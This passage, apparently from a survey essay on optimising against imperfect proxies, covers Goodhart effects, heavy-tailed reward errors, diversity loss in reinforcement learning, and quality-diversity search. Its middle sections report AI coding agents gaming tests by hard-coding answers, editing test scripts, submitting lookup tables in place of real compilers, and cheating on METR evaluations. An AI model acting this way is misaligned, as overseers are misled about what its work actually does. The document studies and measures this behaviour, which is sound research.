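Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). In this example, that means stopping at about 1.9 nats with the smaller dataset and 8.0 nats with the larger one, which in best-of-n sampling correspond to choosing the best of 18 answers and the best of about 8,000. The number of answers a proxy can usefully rank therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons it was trained on. However, the formula can't give an absolute limit without p, a theoretical quantity that nobody has measured for a real model.

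To test how the gain depends on data, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and used the gold model to compare 300 pairs of answers to each, giving 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on increasing amounts of this data, starting at 600 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of n at which the proxy's choice had the highest gold score.

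A straight line in √log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in that peak across ten dataset sizes, and about 95 to 96% when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the preferences. For the smallest proxy without noise, a line in √M explained 80% and a line in M explained 57%. The results were similar when the researchers reweighted all 8,192 answers by proxy score instead of choosing the best of n.

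The evidence for a square root in particular is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for √log M, and fit slightly better once the labels were noisy. √log M fit better for the larger proxies when there was no noise. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Under either curve, each additional comparison adds less than the one before.

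These fits describe the height of the peak but not the divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on when to stop relies mainly on the theory. With 8,192 answers per prompt, the search could not exceed a divergence of about 8 nats. If every answer suited every prompt, that limit should have stopped the peak from rising after about 1,500 comparisons. The peak kept rising up to 300,000, which suggests either that p, the chance that an answer suits a prompt, is below about half a percent or that real proxies learn less from each comparison than the theory's ideal proxy.

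The theory also describes a ceiling on gains in true value, not a decline. To show that a policy can get close to the ceiling, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the best possible estimate of each answer's true value given the data. Optimising that proxy harder can't reduce expected true value, so the gain levels off. A decline requires a proxy that is systematically wrong about some answers, as trained reward models can be. The experiment didn't train a language model against the proxies. Aouad and colleagues leave that test, and tests on human preferences, to future work.

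### When rare errors are enormous

During reinforcement learning, developers often add a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, hoping that the proxy stays accurate nearby. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no more for the gold score than stopping early would have, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty can fail to protect true value at all if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

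A model can exploit a heavy tail by very rarely producing an answer that the proxy enormously overrates, and otherwise behaving normally. Suppose it produces answers that the proxy overrates by more than t with probability 10/t. That raises its average proxy score by at least 10, however large t is. The KL divergence depends on how rare such errors were originally. The original probability of an error above t is 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case below and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

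| Size of error, t | New probability of a larger error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the model can keep its higher proxy score while its divergence shrinks towards zero, so even a severe penalty doesn't discourage the strategy. The model's true value stays close to where it started because nearly all its answers are the same as before. With the light tail, the same gain always takes about 10 nats of divergence. "Catastrophic" here means that the model ends up no better than it was before optimisation, not that it becomes worse. The proof shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

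Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty then raises true value without limit. But light tails aren't enough without independence. In one of their examples, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from average, but for the rest it has a light-tailed random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 5, mediocre ones with a lucky error outnumber excellent ones by more than 10,000 to one. Raising the threshold increases that ratio.

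They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model. With the larger reward model, they also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model and searched for strings that it would score unusually highly. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random strings. The best string they found was so improbable that a chat model producing it 1% of the time would diverge by about 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. However, no search can cover every possible string, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

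If the errors were also independent of true value, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because answers that exploit a proxy's mistakes may also have features that people dislike. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones. Developers could remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but a capped reward can fail to reflect what they want. For example, a share-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to consider how far a gain or loss exceeds the cap.

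### Programs that pass tests without doing the task

When the candidates are programs, the proxy is often a set of automated tests, and a flaw in the tests can give a useless program full marks. Researchers who evolve programs met this problem long before language models could write software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects their first-hand accounts, and a forum post about it, *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms*, retells one. The scorer compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One program had deleted the answer files. The anecdote shows an inflated score, but it includes no measurements of how well the programs worked before the deletion.

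In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave a similar opportunity to AI coding agents, which write, run and edit programs with little human help. The researchers took 154 hard programming problems from an existing benchmark and put each in a folder with tests that the agent could read and edit. They withheld up to ten more tests for each problem. They counted a submission as reward hacking if it contained stored answers to particular tests instead of a general solution, or if the agent had changed the tests to make them easier to pass.

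Such exploits were rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, stored answers on one problem, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on three. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored none, but it once edited the testing script while submitting a correct program. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. On those, Codex stored answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate, but agents seem much more likely to cheat when an honest solution may fail.

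Claude Code also submitted partial solutions on about a fifth of the 145 sound problems. These used some real method but took shortcuts, such as solving small cases and guessing the rest. Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Three partial solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, while a few honest programs failed a hidden test because of a single oversight. Language models that read the submitted code detected cheating better than the tests did. On the sound problems, GPT-5 caught every confirmed case and wrongly flagged one honest program, although people had confirmed only a dozen cases in all.

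Those three agents date from 2025. Gabor and colleagues also tested a wider range of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simpler shared set-up. They found no clear overall trend over time, though Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. That may be because the problems had become easier for them. If so, they might still cheat on harder ones. These results show that cheating inflated scores, but they can't show that it lowered true value, because there is no earlier or alternative submission to compare with the exploit. An agent that stored answers might otherwise have submitted an honest program that was also wrong.

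*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much larger tasks. The 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests check that the features work together, as the specification also requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

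The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden pass rates varied widely and were lower for weaker models. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was larger on larger tasks, and its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, so some short programs had large gaps and some long ones did not.

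Much of this gap arose without cheating in the ordinary sense. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each feature separately and failed to pass information between them. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9. But the gap for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, grew by 25 points, and several other gaps hardly changed. Some agents evidently couldn't build what the hidden tests required, even with a clearer target.

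A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision also had a gap of 14.5 points, even though nobody had optimised it on SpecBench's tests. It mostly failed by accepting invalid programs, an error its own test suite had never checked for. A positive gap therefore means the visible score overstates the program's quality, but not necessarily that optimisation made the program worse.

In one SpecBench run, optimisation made the result worse. Codex was working on a C compiler under the control of AIDE, a search program that builds a tree of candidate programs and uses visible test scores to decide which to develop. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. AIDE selected the table over the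 genuine compiler because the table had the higher visible score.

Zhao and colleagues also include an earlier study that followed searches for 100 steps. Agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the kernel's speed on its own, and the true measure was how fast a whole model trained with it. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster alone but training did not speed up. The gap between success rates on the two measures grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Some of those kernels left training speed unchanged, so the figures mix inflated scores with real losses.

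When the agents were asked to review their own search for signs of cheating after each apparent improvement, the share of kernels with a false gain fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of ten algorithm problems, the same intervention raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### A time horizon that depends on how cheating counts

Exploits can also make a model's ability difficult to measure. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day.

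METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. The model's estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
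|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. The highest counts cheating as success and is far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also notes that the rate of cheating can depend on how it words the instructions.

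The 270-hour figure is an inflated score. METR tested the model only after training, so we can't tell from the result whether optimisation reduced the model's real ability. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Transformer puts the 11.3-hour estimate roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

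## Do good alternatives disappear even when the score is correct?

A search can lose good candidates even when its score measures true value exactly. The bridge designer deletes 999 candidates at once. A genetic algorithm, which builds each new population by copying and altering the better members of the last, loses good candidates over several generations.

In a common version called tournament selection, the algorithm draws two candidates at random, copies the higher-scoring one into the next generation, and repeats this until the new population is full. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991), worked out how quickly the best candidate takes over if the algorithm only copies candidates and never alters them. A place goes to some other candidate only if both draws miss the best one. If the others make up a share Q of the population,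 their expected share is therefore Q² in the next generation, Q⁴ in the one after, and so on. With n candidates in the population and s in each tournament, a single best candidate fills all but one place after about

(ln n + ln ln n) / ln s

generations. For 1,024 candidates in tournaments of two, this takeover time is 12.8 generations. The best candidate holds about 3% of the places after five generations, 63% after ten and 98% after twelve.

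The second-best candidate spreads at first because it beats everything except the best, and it holds about 24% of the places after nine generations. By generation 13, its expected number of copies is about 1/3. The size of the gap between the top two scores doesn't matter, because the result of a tournament depends only on which score is higher.

The speed of takeover depends heavily on the selection rule. Takeover takes a little over three generations with tournaments of sixteen, but about 7,100 if the algorithm picks candidates with probability proportional to their scores and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In practice, mutation can bring back what the population has lost, but Goldberg and Deb warn that the wait grows exponentially with the number of parts that must reappear together.

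### Losing equals by chance

Selection can also remove candidates that are as good as the survivors. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, gave every candidate the same score, so only chance could change the population. If the algorithm fills each of N places with an independent random draw, the probability that a given candidate is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%. Without mutation, a candidate that is not drawn never returns.

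The process ran until every member of the population was identical. This took 205 generations on average with 100 candidates, 394 with 200 and 818 with 400, so the time grows roughly in proportion to the population. With only two kinds of candidate at the start, a population of 100 became uniform after about 130 generations. At that rate, two equally good kinds in a population of 1,024 would coexist for around 1,300 generations, a hundred times the takeover time.

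Chance can eliminate a candidate much faster when it has only one copy. In the first generation of the tournaments above, the best candidate has a 13.5% chance of never being drawn. Goldberg and Deb's formula for expected shares does not account for this.

Stochastic universal sampling avoids this kind of loss by giving equally scored candidates exactly one copy each. Gulayeva and colleagues' populations lost nothing under it in 100,000 generations, but it protects a candidate only while its score ties with the others.

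### What a KL penalty keeps

Training a language model by reinforcement learning raises the same problem, with probabilities in place of copies. With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, so a larger β means a stronger penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result of this training:

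final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward/β).

Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the objective in proportion to the difference between the two answers in reward − β log(final probability/starting probability). At the optimum no such move can improve the objective, so this expression must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging it gives the formula.

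Suppose a model knows two correct strategies for a problem and uses them in the ratio 9 to 1. If both earn the same reward, the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that a standard training algorithm preserves such ratios if it converges. In that case, training neither narrows the choice between the strategies nor makes it more even.

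Suppose the more common strategy scores 0.1 higher, perhaps because users prefer its slightly shorter solutions. With β at 0.01, this multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, to about 198,000 to 1. With β at 0.1, the odds would be only 24 to 1. If the rarer strategy had scored 0.1 higher instead, it would lead by about 2,400 to 1 at the smaller β. The score is correct in every case, but a small real advantage can almost eliminate a strategy that also works.

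Changing the penalty to forward KL makes this less severe. Forward KL averages over the starting model's answers, while the usual penalty averages over the trained model's. In the example above, forward KL would leave the ratio at about 108 to 1, so someone who sampled a few hundred answers would probably still see the rarer strategy. However, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that even with forward KL, one strategy takes nearly all the probability if its lead in reward is large enough compared with β.

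*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to maximising average reward. A KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which makes probabilities proportional to rewards. With rewards of 1.1 and 1.0, the two strategies would then have probabilities of 52% and 48%.

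Equal rewards may not protect the rarer strategy in practice, because a real model can't always reach the theoretical optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small enough, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs staying close to the starting model, and that a model can get such a gain by concentrating on a few valid answers. Suppose a model makes errors 1% of the time if it keeps both strategies but only 0.1% if it always uses the more common one. Dropping the rarer strategy raises the average reward by 0.009. At a β of 0.01, the extra penalty for moving away from the starting model is only about 0.001.

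Without any penalty, every mixture of equally rewarded strategies scores the same. The objective then does nothing to preserve the rarer strategy, and random variation in training may remove it, much as chance removes equally scored candidates from a genetic algorithm.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that training on human preferences makes a language model's outputs less diverse. But a learned model of preferences is a faulty score, so some of the variety lost in training could have been good. Researchers can get closer to a correct score by using problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or coding tasks with tests. This score can still occasionally be wrong, because bad reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

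*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after this kind of training using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On maths, coding and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

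In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 maths problems and also tested it on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
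| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled single-attempt accuracy on new problems and reduced pass@256 by less than a point. The last 150 steps raised single-attempt accuracy by only 1.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 2.7 points. By the end, the model solved about 43 fewer of the new problems within 256 attempts than it did at the start. Early training doesn't always lower pass@256. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the resulting models had a slightly higher pass@256 on the new problems than the starting model.

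The pattern is similar for individual problems. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 23 and a trained version solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. On a sample of coding problems, the model after training could no longer solve four problems it had solved before, but could solve one new one.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain the starting models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable competition problems. After they set aside one ambiguous case, the starting model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model did for four of six. Guessing is also much less likely to succeed on code, where a program must pass every test.

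The formula for the optimum doesn't predict this loss. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the optimum makes every correct answer more likely, so pass@k should rise for every k, but pass@256 fell even on the training problems. Part of the cause may be that training samples too few answers. The algorithm drew eight answers to each problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of these groups contain a correct answer, and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce in the rest. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters and may make the rare solution even rarer.

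This experiment used no KL penalty. When Yue and colleagues added a weak one (β = 0.001), single-attempt accuracy stayed about the same but pass@128 was much lower. They also made the trained model sample more randomly to match the starting model's variety, but this recovered only part of the loss.

### The sharpening tax

Models see a lot of maths and code before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already know most of the useful solutions. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens to agents, which use tools over many steps and have seen fewer examples of such work. They compared 14 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with a version that its developer had trained further. They tested every pair on three benchmarks covering tool use and shopping on a simulated website,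 giving 42 cases, with 128 attempts at each task.

They first measure how much a model gains from retries. For K attempts, this is

S(K) = [average of (pass@K − pass@k) for k = 1 to K − 1] / (1 − pass@1).

S(K) is calculated only from tasks that a model fails on its first attempt. A task counts for more the later the model first solves it, and for nothing if the model doesn't solve it within K attempts. The sharpening tax is the base model's S(K) minus the further-trained model's. At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 cases.

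A positive tax doesn't always mean that the model has lost solutions, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose training raises the success rate on every task from 10% to 50%. The model solves practically every task within 128 attempts both before and after training, but it needs fewer retries afterwards, so the tax is about 0.06. In one of their experiments, by contrast, the tax was only 0.039 even though training had cut pass@128 by 15 points. The tax is therefore a poor measure of how many solutions have disappeared unless it is reported with pass@k.

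The losses were large for some models. The base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B solved 87.6% of the shopping tasks at least once in 128 attempts, but it solved none of them every time. The further-trained version solved 26% every time and another 30% some of the time. It never solved the remaining 44%, compared with 12.4% for the base version. The base version overtook the further-trained one after about three attempts per task. The base version of a smaller Gemma model still hadn't caught up with its further-trained version after 128 attempts.

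Base models don't generally have the advantage at moderate numbers of attempts. Across eight of the pairs, the further-trained versions solved an average of 62% of tasks on one tool-use benchmark within 32 attempts, while the base models solved 49%. On the other two benchmarks, the averages differed by no more than three points.

These comparisons can't show which part of the training caused the losses, because the developers haven't fully disclosed their methods and probably used more than reinforcement learning. The base models also used a different interface, which Oh and colleagues wrote to help those models call tools.

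In a smaller experiment that isolated reinforcement learning, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with a standard algorithm called PPO. Single-attempt success on new puzzles rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but pass@128, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 128 attempts, fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then repeated the training, sampling more randomly on puzzles the model kept failing and less randomly on those it had mastered. Single-attempt success rose to 61.1%, and pass@128 fell only to 69.7%. At least in this game, training could raise accuracy while avoiding much of the loss in coverage.

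### Losses that pass@k cannot detect

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k answers is correct, whether or not the correct answers differ. In the earlier example both strategies are correct, so pass@k is 100% whether the ratio is 9 to 1 or 198,000 to 1. A model could lose every method but one for each problem without any change in pass@k.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports a case close to this. Two ways of training a small model on a task called PantryPlan, one with a strong KL penalty and the other on stored correct answers, gave similar pass@8 scores of 0.825 and 0.797 respectively. On the paper's measure of diversity, the model scored 0.91 before training, 0.931 after training with the KL penalty, and 0.557 after training on stored answers.

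A high diversity score can also be misleading. On a maths task in the same paper, the KL penalty again gave a higher diversity score than the other method (0.099 against 0.039), but it reduced pass@8 to 0.207, compared with 0.816 for the other method.

A fall in pass@k is therefore a greater loss than losing one strategy among several, because the model no longer finds any correct answer within k attempts. Even then, the solution may only have become rarer, and more attempts might find it again. Yue and colleagues point out that with an astronomically large k, even random text would contain a correct solution.

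### Whether training can add solutions

Most people who ask a model a question want one good answer. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, training raised the chance of getting one on a new problem from 10% to 28%. The starting model's higher pass@256 is useful only to someone who can run hundreds of attempts and tell which of them is correct. A mathematician with a proof checker might be able to do this, but a customer who asks an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes can't. Reliability also matters, and in experiments by Oh and colleagues, base models almost never succeeded on every one of many attempts at a task, while the further-trained models were much more consistent.

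Some researchers also dispute that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training can expand the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the starting model. But pass@256 was still falling when their run ended, so extra steps are unlikely to be enough unless something else changes, such as the mix of problems or how widely the model explores.

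Programs that taught themselves Go found new strategies through reinforcement learning, but Yue and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder for a language model because it has vastly more possible outputs. It earns rewards only because its earlier training already steers it towards sensible answers. Answers very different from these are mostly nonsense and earn nothing, so training seldom reinforces them. A stronger model can supply what exploration misses. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, beat its own starting model at every k they tried.

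Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new solution. Suppose a model has a one in 100,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 1,024 attempts it has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, so a researcher will almost certainly record the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the chance to 10%, the solution will look new, although the model could have produced it before training.

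Improving familiar steps can have the same effect. If a model gets each of a problem's six independent steps right 10% of the time, it has a one in a million chance of solving the problem. If training raises each step to 90%, that chance rises to about 53%. Reinforcement learning could therefore appear to add solutions on problems like this. On problems that the starting model already solves once in a hundred attempts, training has little room to raise the success rate at large k and could lower it.

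## How do novelty search and quality-diversity archives work?

Dropping low-scoring candidates can also prevent a search from reaching the best ones. Suppose a robot must drive through a maze, and its score is how close it is to the exit when time runs out. One dead end stops two metres from the exit, on the wrong side of a wall. The only route to the exit first leads ten metres away from it. The score correctly ranks robots in the dead end as closer to the exit, so a search that keeps the highest scorers will fill up with them and drop the robots that have started along the real route.

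Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call problems like this deceptive, meaning that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time by following the score. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them free. The robot that has gone ten metres the wrong way is a stepping stone, a candidate that scores poorly on the final objective but can lead to one that scores well.

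A designer who knew the route could reward each stage. Lehman and Stanley point out that this gets harder as goals become more ambitious, because nobody knows the stages in advance. Other methods make similar candidates compete mainly with each other, so one type takes over more slowly. The score still guides these searches, so a maze with enough dead ends can trap them.

### Novelty search

Novelty search ignores the score and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The user decides how to describe behaviour, for example by where the robot stops, and how to measure the distance between two behaviours. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

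ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)].

The neighbours μ₁ to μₖ come from the current population and an archive of past candidates. A candidate enters the archive permanently if its novelty is above a set threshold.

If k = 3, a robot that stops in the dead end 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 0.2, the average of those distances. Another robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, 4, 5 and 6 metres from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 5. The search breeds from the second robot even though it is further from the exit. As more robots reach that corridor, stopping there becomes less novel, and a robot has to go somewhere else to get a high novelty score. The archive also makes the search less likely to return to places it has already explored.

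Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search is faster than trying every possible robot because there are far fewer behaviours than robots. A vast number of different control programs, for example, all stop at the same spot. They also combined novelty search with a method that starts with small neural networks and gradually enlarges them, so simple behaviours tend to come first. A two-legged robot begins by falling over in various ways. Once the search has tried those, it can only find something new by keeping the robot upright for longer. In their maze and walking experiments, novelty search worked better than following the score, which they used only to measure success in the novelty search runs.

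### MAP-Elites

Novelty search's archive records where the search has been, but it stores good and bad candidates alike. Quality-diversity algorithms also try to make each stored candidate good of its kind. The most widely used is MAP-Elites, described in full in Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses a score and a few descriptors, which are the features used to tell candidates apart. Dividing each descriptor's range into intervals splits the descriptor space into cells. Each cell holds one elite, the highest-scoring candidate found there so far.

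The algorithm generates some random candidates and puts the best one for each cell into the archive. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its elite.
2. Change the copy at random, or combine it with another elite.
3. Measure the new candidate's score and descriptors.
4. Store the new candidate if its cell is empty or its score beats the current elite's, in which case the old elite is discarded. Otherwise, discard the new candidate.

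Suppose the bridge designer scores her designs out of 100 for cheapness. Her descriptors are clearance and rust resistance, each divided into low, medium and high, which gives a 3-by-3 grid. The scores below are invented.

| Design | Made by changing | Clearance | Rust resistance | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – (random start) | Low | Low | 60 | Fills an empty cell |
| B | A | Medium | Low | 48 | Fills an empty cell |
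| C | B | High | Medium | 35 | Fills an empty cell |
| D | A | Low | Low | 72 | Replaces A |
| E | D | Low | Low | 71 | Discarded |

The archive keeps design B even though it costs more than A. A search that kept only the cheapest design would have dropped B and never made C from it, and she will want C when the port asks for more clearance.

MAP-Elites discards design E, which has the second-highest score of the five, because E competes only with D and scores one point less. Design C stays in the archive with less than half E's score. MAP-Elites preserves only the differences that the designer chose to measure. For example, E's deck might be wide enough for a tram line, but MAP-Elites would still discard E because neither the score nor the descriptors record this.

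Some of the nine cells may stay empty, either because no possible design has that combination of features or because the search fails to find one. MAP-Elites can't aim directly at an empty cell, since it has to change a design before it can measure which cell the result belongs to.

### Coverage and QD-score

Researchers commonly describe an archive with two numbers. Coverage is the number or share of filled cells, here three out of nine. The QD-score is the sum of the elites' scores, here 72 + 48 + 35 = 155.

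Two very different archives can have the same QD-score. One might hold two good bridge designs that score 80 and 75. Another might fill all nine cells with poor designs, four that score 20 and five that score 15. Both have a QD-score of 155.

The comparison also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 50 points to every score would leave the designs unchanged but raise the first archive's total to 255 and the second's to 605. If some scores were negative, filling an empty cell could lower the total.

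Reporting coverage as well would separate these two archives, but not every pair. For example, two archives could each hold three designs with the same scores, with all three at low clearance in one archive and one at each level of clearance in the other. For this reason, Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, judge a collection by its coverage, the quality of its solutions, and how evenly it covers the space.

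### Archives without a grid

Before MAP-Elites, Lehman and Stanley added quality to novelty search in a method called novelty search with local competition. It jointly optimises two scores, a candidate's novelty and the number of its k nearest neighbours in the archive that it outperforms. A heavy creature that walks faster than most other heavy creatures therefore does well on the second score, even if every light creature is faster.

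Lehman and Stanley used it to evolve the bodies and movements of virtual creatures. They used height, mass and number of active joints as descriptors, and measured quality by walking speed. According to Cully and Demiris, the final population contained 1,000 different species, from massive four-legged walkers to light one-legged hoppers. But the novelty archive didn't improve, because it never replaced the first creature of each type with a better one.

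Archives without a grid are also useful when a grid would be impractical. A grid requires knowing the range of each descriptor in advance, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of descriptors. If each descriptor has ten intervals, two descriptors make 100 cells and six make a million. One alternative is to fix the number of cells and spread them through the space. But Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, warns that with many descriptors the cells become so large that new candidates may all land in the same one.

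An unstructured archive instead accepts a candidate that is at least a minimum distance, l, from everything stored (Janmohamed and Cully, 2025, *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces*). It can also accept a closer candidate that outscores its neighbours, which it then replaces. Exploration stalls if l is too large, because few candidates get in, but when l is too small, candidates hardly compete and the archive fills with poor ones.

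Replacement can also shrink the range that an unstructured archive covers. Suppose l is 2 and the archive holds a candidate at position 0, the edge of the space, with a score of 30. A candidate at position 1.5 with a score of 31 replaces it. The archive now has nothing at the edge, and a candidate at 0 can't get back in unless it scores more than 31. Cully and Demiris call this erosion and propose a different replacement rule to prevent it. A grid avoids this problem because a candidate can replace only the elite of its own cell.

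### Staying longer in a good region

MAP-Elites changes its elites at random, so it tries every direction equally often. CMA-ES, a single-objective optimiser, learns which directions are promising. It draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. A quality-diversity version called CMA-ME ranks candidates by how much they would improve the archive.

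This can make CMA-ME leave a good region too early. In an example from Nikolaidis, a candidate that scores 99 replaces an elite that scored 0.3, an improvement of 98.7. The next candidate lands in the same cell and scores 100, an improvement of only 1. CMA-ME would probably move away, even though better solutions may be nearby.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis address this with an algorithm called CMA-MAE, in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022). Each cell has an acceptance threshold t, and the algorithm measures improvement against t instead of against the elite's score. When a candidate with score f gets in, the threshold changes to

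(1 − α)t + αf,

where α is the archive learning rate, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the threshold starts at 0 and five candidates in a row land in the same cell, each with a score of 100.

| Archive learning rate, α | Improvement credited to each candidate in turn | Equivalent algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | CMA-ES |
| 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 | – |
| 1 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | CMA-ME |

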